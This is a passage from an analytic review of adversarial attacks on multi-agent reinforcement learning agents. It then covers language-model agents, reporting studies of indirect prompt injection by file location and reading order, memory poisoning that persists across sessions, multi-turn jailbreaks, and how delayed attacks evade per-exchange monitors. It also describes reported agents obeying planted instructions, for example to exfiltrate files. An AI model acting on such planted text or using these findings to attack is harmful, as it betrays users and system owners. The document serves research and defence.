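By the same reasoning, the maximum and weighted losses should produce practically the same attack at a junction. Their results in the table differ by up to about 18 points, so roughly that much of any difference might be due to chance or small variations in attack rate.

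Choosing messages by score mattered more in the diagonal predator-prey game. With weighted loss at the highest rate, it lowered the reward to 17.1, compared with 20.8 for choosing messages at random and 35.6 without an attack. It matched or beat random choice in 29 of the 30 scenarios.

### More attacks, less harm

In the large junction, the new method with maximum loss did less harm when the attack rate rose from 0.5 to 0.75, with collisions falling from 18.03 to 14.06. The cars could still have done worse, since the largest-minus-smallest rule caused 22 collisions at a rate of 0.75. The largest-value rule did less harm with each increase in the attack rate.

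Attacking more often can help the cars. When the attacker lowers its threshold, every situation that triggered an attack before still does, and some new ones do too. On a simple account of tempo, this should do more harm. But if one of the extra attacks makes a car stop on an empty stretch of road, the car may reach the next crossing too late for the collision that the attacker could otherwise have caused there.

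Some attacks improved the agents' performance. In the navigation game with observation sharing, the unattacked team earned 1.56. At an attack rate of 0.25, seven of the eight attacks raised this, up to 2.04, and the other left it unchanged. At a rate of 0.75, all eight lowered it, with the maximum loss bringing it down to 0.48. The largest-value rule had the opposite effect on RIAL agents, whose normal reward was 0.68, lowering their reward to 0.43 at the lowest rate and raising it to 0.97 at the highest.

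Standen and colleagues attribute these improvements to imperfect training, since a forced change of action should never help agents whose Q-values are accurate. Imperfect training also weakens every tempo rule that relies on Q-values, because the action the victim rates worst may be quite good.

How the researchers controlled the attack rate might also have affected the results. Because their thresholds couldn't hold the rate steady, they grouped the results into bins 0.125 wide. If a rule seldom triggers once the three agents have gathered at their goal, teams that gather early would tend to have both a low attack rate and a high reward, even if the attack had no effect on them. A fixed schedule with the same number of attacks in every episode would avoid this.

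Evidence from another team suggests that binning alone does not explain the improvements. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked at every step, so their attack rate didn't vary. Strong perturbations made a food-gathering task take up to 285% longer, but in one version of the task, weak ones shortened it by up to 10%. Chance could explain a change that small, but the result fits the idea that a slight disturbance sometimes helps imperfect agents.

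### Why four fixed messages were harder to exploit

RIAL agents were much harder to harm. In the large junction, their reward was −25.8 without an attack and −32.8 under the worst one. No attack significantly reduced the number of prey caught or increased collisions in the small junction. The attacks that had an effect mostly delayed the agents. But in navigation, several attacks at the highest rate removed most or all of the team's reward.

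The small set of messages probably helps. Any two of the four are at least 2 apart, and the attacker can move a message by at most 1, so it can't turn one valid message into another. Standen and colleagues suggest a simple defence that replaces each incoming message with the nearest valid one. At this magnitude, it would undo every change except one that puts the message exactly halfway between two valid ones. An attacker allowed to move messages by 2 could turn one valid message into another, and the defence would accept it. The researchers did not test this or any other defence.

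RIAL may be robust because its agents gain little from their messages, so altering those messages does little harm. Each message has only four possible values and can't convey much, and in navigation RIAL's agents scored less than half as high as agents that shared observations.

The worst attack on RIAL agents in the large junction used the ratio rule, which had been harmless against observation sharing. At the highest rate, it raised collisions from 0.16 to 0.67, although the share of attacks that changed the victim's action rounded to zero. Perhaps the attack caused harm by changing the messages the victim sent to other cars, since RIAL agents choose their next message as well as their next action. The success measure would not include this effect because it counts only changes to the victim's action.

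### Other ways of choosing a victim

The main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of victim choice, because each rule uses the same score to choose both the victim and the step. Andam and colleagues test this effect more cleanly, using attackers with far less access. One of their attacks, Misalign, needs only the agents' observations. It trains a network to predict each agent's observations from those of its teammates, then alters the observations to make these predictions fail, so that the agents no longer agree about their surroundings. The other attack, Hadamard, reads no data and pushes each agent's observation in a different direction, perpendicular to the others.

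One experiment compared choosing victims at random with choosing them using Misalign's network, while applying Hadamard perturbations to a few agents at every step. The network picked the agents whose observations were easiest to predict, on the theory that these observations contain what the team most agrees about. Compared with random choice, the network's choices lowered the team's return by a further 11.5% of its normal level on average in food gathering, and by about 6% in warehouse and StarCraft tasks. The largest extra drop was 57.7%, in a task where agents can collect food only if they all act together. In a few cases, random choice lowered the return slightly more.

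In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues train a policy that picks a new victim at every step and the action to force on it. Their attack, AdapAM, then alters the victim's observation to induce that action. AdapAM has no access to the real agents' networks, so it designs the alterations using replicas trained to imitate them. However, the attacker can control agents' actions while preparing the attack, which gives it more access than this suggests.

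The table shows win rates for StarCraft teams attacked at every step and how well a detector of abnormal actions recognized the attack. The detection measure is the F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. A score of 1 means perfect detection.

| Attack | Win rate, 8 agents | Win rate, 27 agents | Detection score, 27 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% | – |
| AdapAM, one victim chosen at each step | 0% | 28% | 0.36 |
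| The 2020 attack by Lin and colleagues, one fixed victim | 32% | 47% | 0.62 |
| Random noise on every agent | 6% | 23% | 0.91 |

In the larger team, attacking every agent did slightly more damage than AdapAM but was far easier to detect. The comparison between AdapAM and attacking a fixed victim is less clear, because the two attacks also differ in how they choose actions and craft perturbations. Chen and colleagues also varied the attack rate from 15% to 100% of steps, and AdapAM nearly always performed best except in the largest teams.

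Choosing one victim at a time is computationally easy because the attacker only has to compare the agents, but choosing a group is much harder. In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who picks a fixed number of agents at the start of an episode and can't change them later. They prove that finding the most damaging group is NP-hard, and their approximate method beat the alternatives in 17 of 18 tasks. This attacker has no choice of tempo, so victim choice can matter even when timing is fixed.

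### Varying time and target separately

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing timing and victim choice as separate factors. Its attacker forces one randomly chosen StarCraft unit to take a bad action, then for the next three steps does the same to the teammates most likely to help that unit. A planner predicts how much a whole attack sequence would reduce the team's Q-value and favours starting when the predicted reduction is largest.

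Across six StarCraft maps, ordinary teams won 98.7% of games without an attack and 39.4% under this attack. They won 78.6% when the attacker chose steps, agents and actions at random, and 69.6% against an earlier attack on one agent at a time. Some of the difference may come from the number of agents attacked, since a four-step sequence with three follow-up victims can alter ten actions, while an attack on a single agent can alter four.

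Lee and colleagues then varied timing and victim choice separately on two maps. Starting at random steps weakened the attack, even with the same total number of attacks. Picking the teammates nearest to the first victim, instead of those most likely to respond, also weakened it.

Teams trained against the attack were more robust and won 93.4% of their games against it. Concentrating the training attacks on only the most critical steps made the teams less robust, as did spreading the attacks too evenly. The most damaging attack tempo is therefore not necessarily the best one for training a defence.

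These experiments support recording tempo, victim and message separately, since each can change the damage while the attacker's channel stays the same. In the large junction, attacks on messages at the same rate of 0.25 produced rewards from −28.5 to −169.8, so means and attack rate alone are weak predictors of how dangerous an attack is. But the effects of these choices can't be added together, because a rule that works with three actions may be useless with two, and attacking more often can undo the benefit of choosing the right moments.

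Standen and colleagues did not vary timing and victim choice independently, although they could have used one score to choose steps and another to choose victims. They also designed the framework, the new attack and the versions of the older rules that served as baselines. The work of Andam, Chen, Lee and their colleagues is better evidence that the distinctions matter, because none of them set out to test the framework. Standen and colleagues have published their code, so another group could test timing and victim choice separately.

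## Applying means and tempo to language-model agents

In an agent built on a large language model, software gives the model a task as text, and the model replies with a request to use a tool, such as a search engine or an email program. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model takes as input when it chooses its next action. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. Many of these agents also save notes to a memory that outlasts the task, and some exchange messages with other agents.

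A language-model agent still runs in a loop of observation and action. A tool call and its result make up a time step, a task is an episode, and the model's trained weights supply most of the policy. The main difference is that the user's instructions and the material the agent reads arrive in the same form. Prompt injection exploits this. If the model mistakes a sentence in an email for an instruction, that sentence can give the assistant a new task, whereas a false sensor reading can mislead a car about the road but can't give it a new destination.

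### The five vectors in an agent that reads text

The survey by Standen and colleagues covers agents trained by reinforcement learning, and none of the studies of language-model agents discussed below uses its five vectors. The studies and catalogues describe the channels, but the labels in this table come from applying the survey's definitions to an imaginary office assistant.

| Vector | Nearest equivalent for an office assistant |
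|---|---|
| Action perturbation | A compromised email tool sends something other than what the model wrote |
| Observation perturbation | Someone edits a file that the assistant will read |
| Communication perturbation | Someone alters a message from another agent on its way |
| Malicious communication | A stranger sends the assistant an email containing instructions |
| Natural adversarial example | Someone publishes a web page or a review, as anyone may |

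The first three fit well. The last two overlap, because sending an email is also something anyone may do. Two other channels, tool descriptions and the agent's memory, are harder to place. The model reads tool descriptions, but they also define its possible actions. A single change to the agent's memory can affect many later tasks.

### Who may write what the agent reads?

An instruction hidden in a web page could be classified as either an altered observation or a permitted move. For *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built test environments with 36 places where an attacker might plant an instruction. Almost anyone can write to some of these, such as hotel reviews and the memo line of an incoming bank transfer. Others, such as the source files of a software project, normally require permission to edit. The paper treats all 36 as content that the attacker can modify,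 which is closest to observation perturbation.

Classifying by access separates the two groups. Posting a review is a legal move, while breaking into a project and editing its files alters an observation. Tighter editing rights would help a defender protect the files but not the reviews, because strangers are supposed to write those.

The other test is whether the victim could safely ignore the change. It gives a different result, because an assistant loses nothing by ignoring an instruction in a hotel review. By this test, both the review and the edited file resemble false observations. It therefore seems best to record the attacker's access as the means, and to note separately that the attack works by getting the agent to treat information as an instruction.

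### A memory planted once and used later

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, study an attacker who adds text to one tool result and then does nothing more. They describe the agent's memory with two functions:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t) and c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Here τ_t is everything that happened in session t, and U updates the memory M after the session ends. At the start of session t, ρ searches the memory for entries relevant to the user's request x_t and adds them to the context as c_t. If U stores the planted instruction, ρ may return it in any later session.

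The attacker chooses when to plant the instruction, but the user's requests and the memory software determine when the agent retrieves it. Attacker D's backdoor needed a sticker as a trigger, whereas an ordinary question can trigger a false memory. The attack's stage is also ambiguous, because the agent now responds differently to the same request even though its weights haven't changed, as they would in training in the usual sense. As with agents that keep learning after release, the clearest record has separate entries for the planting and for each later use.

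Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on sequences of tasks from a single area, such as banking. The attacker always planted the text in the first session. The last column shows results after another language model rewrote the text to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | Runs in which the text entered memory | Later tasks in which it was retrieved | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed it | The same, with rewritten text |
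|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Every attack in the table has the same means and tempo, so these labels can't explain why the agent obeyed much more often with some systems than with others. Graphiti, for example, stored the text nearly every time, but its search returns short facts about how things are related, which can leave out the instruction.

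The planted text also spread to newer entries. Even without the rewriting, A-MEM returned both the original entry and newer ones containing the instruction in 31.7% of the sessions where it returned any planted text. A defender may therefore have to find several entries that came from one planted text.

Timing still mattered, since planting the text halfway through the sequence usually weakened the attack, most of all with Letta. In tests where the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations and the tasks covered several kinds of work, agents obeyed the planted text in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and those with Letta never did.

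The user's later requests matter even more. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, planted false memories about the user and then gave six models new tasks. The memory software retrieved false memories meant to change the agent's actions in 94% to 98% of tasks on a related subject and 13% to 18% of unrelated tasks. Once such a memory was in the context, the models acted on it in 60% to 89% of related tasks and 6% to 17% of unrelated ones.

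A monitor that examines one exchange at a time would have trouble detecting such an attack. As *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, the planting ends before the harmful action begins, possibly weeks before, so the two never appear in the same exchange.

### Requests spread over many turns, and trusted colleagues

In a multi-turn attack, a user who expects the model to refuse a harmful request starts with harmless questions and gradually works towards the real aim. The research organisation MITRE (2026) maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry on jailbreaks (attacks that get a model past its safety rules) cites two multi-turn methods, Crescendo and Echo Chamber.

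The means is a legal move, since users are allowed to write messages. The tempo is less clear. The attacker wrote every message, which suggests an attack rate of 1, but each message might be acceptable by itself, which suggests a rate near 0. The old attack on a network detector, in which junk traffic grew by a few per cent a week, was ambiguous in the same way. It makes more sense to classify the whole conversation as one attack and record its length.

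The survey's definition of an attack also fits poorly, because it requires the target to perform worse or act against its own interest. A jailbroken assistant may do what its user asked, and do it well, while the harm falls on other people.

A compromised agent can also pass an attack to other agents. Suppose one agent reads a planted instruction on a web page and passes it to a second agent that can make payments. The first agent faces a legal move by an outsider, while the second receives a malicious message from a trusted colleague. A record of the attacker's own acts would miss the second step, because the attacker acted only once. Message verification wouldn't help, as with Xue and colleagues' malicious team member, although in their case the attacker controlled the sender throughout. ATLAS also includes prompts that make a model copy them into its output, which lets them spread to other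 models with no further work by the attacker.

### What ATLAS and the OWASP list record

Version 2026.07 of ATLAS groups techniques under 16 tactics, which MITRE defines by the attacker's goal. The tactics include Initial Access, Persistence (keeping a foothold), Lateral Movement (reaching other parts of the system) and Exfiltration (stealing data). The security company Zenity worked with MITRE on the first 14 techniques and subtechniques specific to agents.

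ATLAS's technique records have fields for the type of system and for maturity, which ranges from "feasible" to "realized", but none for timing. Some tactics imply an order. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) divides ATLAS into pre-attack phases, such as reconnaissance, and attack phases. But a technique's purpose doesn't reliably show its stage. For example, the tactic AI Attack Staging covers both training a replica offline, which doesn't affect the victim, and poisoning the victim's own model.

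The descriptions of individual techniques do include timing and means. RAG Poisoning, for example, targets retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's context. MITRE describes the aim as contaminating "a future thread", a phrase that indicates both the channel and the delay.

The other catalogue comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* dates the 2026 edition to 9 December 2025. Giskard (2025) lists its ten risks:

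- Agent Goal Hijack
- Tool Misuse and Exploitation
- Identity and Privilege Abuse
- Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities
- Unexpected Code Execution
- Memory & Context Poisoning
- Insecure Inter-Agent Communication
- Cascading Failures
- Human-Agent Trust Exploitation
- Rogue Agents

The list mixes several principles of classification. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication names a channel, Agent Goal Hijack an effect, and Identity and Privilege Abuse a weakness in how the owner set up the agent. This suits a checklist of things to fix, but one attack can easily match three entries. The clearest reference to timing is in the description of memory poisoning, which Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* says triggers risky behaviour "across sessions or agents".

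One documented case to classify comes from Pulipaka and colleagues, who took attacks that had succeeded in their simulations and tried them by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites. The attacks planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on each. The attack therefore works on real products, but a fresh attempt would succeed less often, because the researchers had selected successful attacks. In the simulations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the false memories meant to change an agent's actions.

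Suppose the false memory is one of the paper's examples, that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. Applying each scheme's definitions gives these labels:

| Scheme | Planting the memory | Using it later |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection, for the purpose of Persistence | Exfiltration |
| OWASP | Memory & Context Poisoning | Agent Goal Hijack; Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
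| Means and tempo | Legal move if the attacker wrote the document, altered observation if the attacker edited someone else's; one step | No new act by the attacker; altered context whenever the assistant retrieves the memory |

Only the last row shows that the attacker needs access just once, and only ATLAS records why the attacker wants the memory to last. The owner can use OWASP's labels to identify which parts of the system to protect. An incident report could usefully include all three.

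### Measurements of channel and timing

Guo and colleagues placed the same text in different parts of a software project and counted how often the agent carried out the instruction in it, excluding runs in which the agent never read the text. They also tried placing it in the user's prompt and in a tool description. The results for GPT-5.4 on three of the seven harmful goals were as follows.

| Where the instruction appeared | List every file for the attacker | Add insecure database code | Copy the system's account file |
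|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool description | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| README file | 86% | 79% | 17% |
| TODO file | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% |

The bottom four rows would all count as observation perturbation if the attacker had edited the files, yet success rates on the first goal ranged from 19% to 86%. The agent apparently gives more weight to files that normally contain instructions for people working on the project. For these agents, a useful record of means has to include the kind of document as well as the vector.

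The fixed text's success rate across all the coding tests also varied widely by agent, from 67.0% against Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.6% against GPT-5.6 and zero against Claude Opus 5. But a low success rate for one fixed text is weak evidence that an agent is safe. In a separate set of office and travel tasks, three standard texts never worked on GPT-5.4, but text from an attacker model that Guo and colleagues had trained against the older GPT-4o worked in 33.3% of tests.

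Timing is harder to measure because the agent may finish before it reaches the planted instruction. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, gave GPT-4o-mini 20 tasks and moved the instruction from the first tool result to the fifth. The last column below shows the number of successes divided by the number of runs in which the agent reached the instruction.

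| Tool result with the instruction | Successes in 20 runs | Runs that reached it | Success rate among those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 18 | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 7 | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 7 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The overall success rate fell from 60% to 20% when the instruction moved from the first result to the second, mostly because more agents finished before reaching it. Among runs that reached the instruction, the rate fell only from 67% to 57%. No task required more than three tool calls, so the last two rows are weak evidence about longer tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the instruction, but in 9 of its 20 runs with the instruction in the first result, it didn't call a tool and so never saw the instruction.

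Guo and colleagues tested reading order more directly, with 1,440 runs of one task in which the agent read four sources in every possible order. The attack succeeded in 6.8% of runs when the agent read the altered source first, and in 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9% when it came second, third and fourth. The confidence intervals overlap, but with rates this low the test could easily miss a moderate effect. *ToolHazard* (2026) reports that earlier instructions consistently worked better, but *VPI-Bench* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late instructions and Sonnet 3.7 to early ones. There seems to be no general rule about which moment is most dangerous.

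### Magnitude, steps and reward in a world of text

The formal models limit an attack's magnitude by capping the distance between the true observation and the altered one. Text has no obvious equivalent. Adding the three letters of "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while adding a page of nonsense may change nothing. The planted text's share of the document isn't a good substitute either. Guo and colleagues compared 15 files of different lengths and found only a weak, statistically insignificant tendency for the attack to fail more often in longer ones.

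Wording may matter more than length. Rashidi tried four phrasings of the same demand, and success ranged from 25% for a plain request to 75% for one that assigned the agent a new role. Rashidi compared each phrasing only with an authoritative one and found no significant difference, but a gap as large as that between the plain request and the role assignment would arise by chance only about four times in a thousand.

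Scope carries over better, since an experimenter can specify which document the attacker changes and where. In Guo and colleagues' office and travel tasks, GPT-4o followed 51.2% of instructions placed at the end of a document and 39.5% of those placed at the start. This difference is one of scope rather than tempo because the agent receives the whole document in one step.

Attack rate depends on what counts as a step. A tool call may look up a date or run a program for an hour, and Yang and colleagues let the number of calls vary between sessions. Suppose an assistant handles ten tasks with five tool calls each. An attacker alters one tool result in the first task, and the assistant stores it in memory and retrieves it in four later tasks. The attacker altered 1 of 50 tool results, a rate of 0.02, but planted text was in the context during 5 of 10 tasks, a rate of 0.5.

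The threshold rules for choosing steps don't carry over either. They require Q-values, which language-model agents don't normally compute, and an attacker who can choose when to strike. Planted text can't take effect until the agent reads it. In Guo and colleagues' coding tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and TODO files in fewer than 5% of runs, so text planted there would usually have gone unread.

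Impact is the hardest quantity to replace. A deployed assistant usually receives no reward, so researchers check whether it completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. They call the second result "attack success", although it is much closer to harm than a changed action is. The two results can be independent. Guo and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded in 33.3% of tests against GPT-5.4, but the agent scored 88.9% on its users' tasks, the same as without an attack, so the attack had no impact as measured by lost performance.

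Counting successful attacks doesn't measure their severity. Yang and colleagues score each session as 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's goal and 0 if it didn't, so recommending a particular hotel counts the same as making an unauthorised bank transfer. Anyone using the score to set priorities has to rate the severity of each goal separately.
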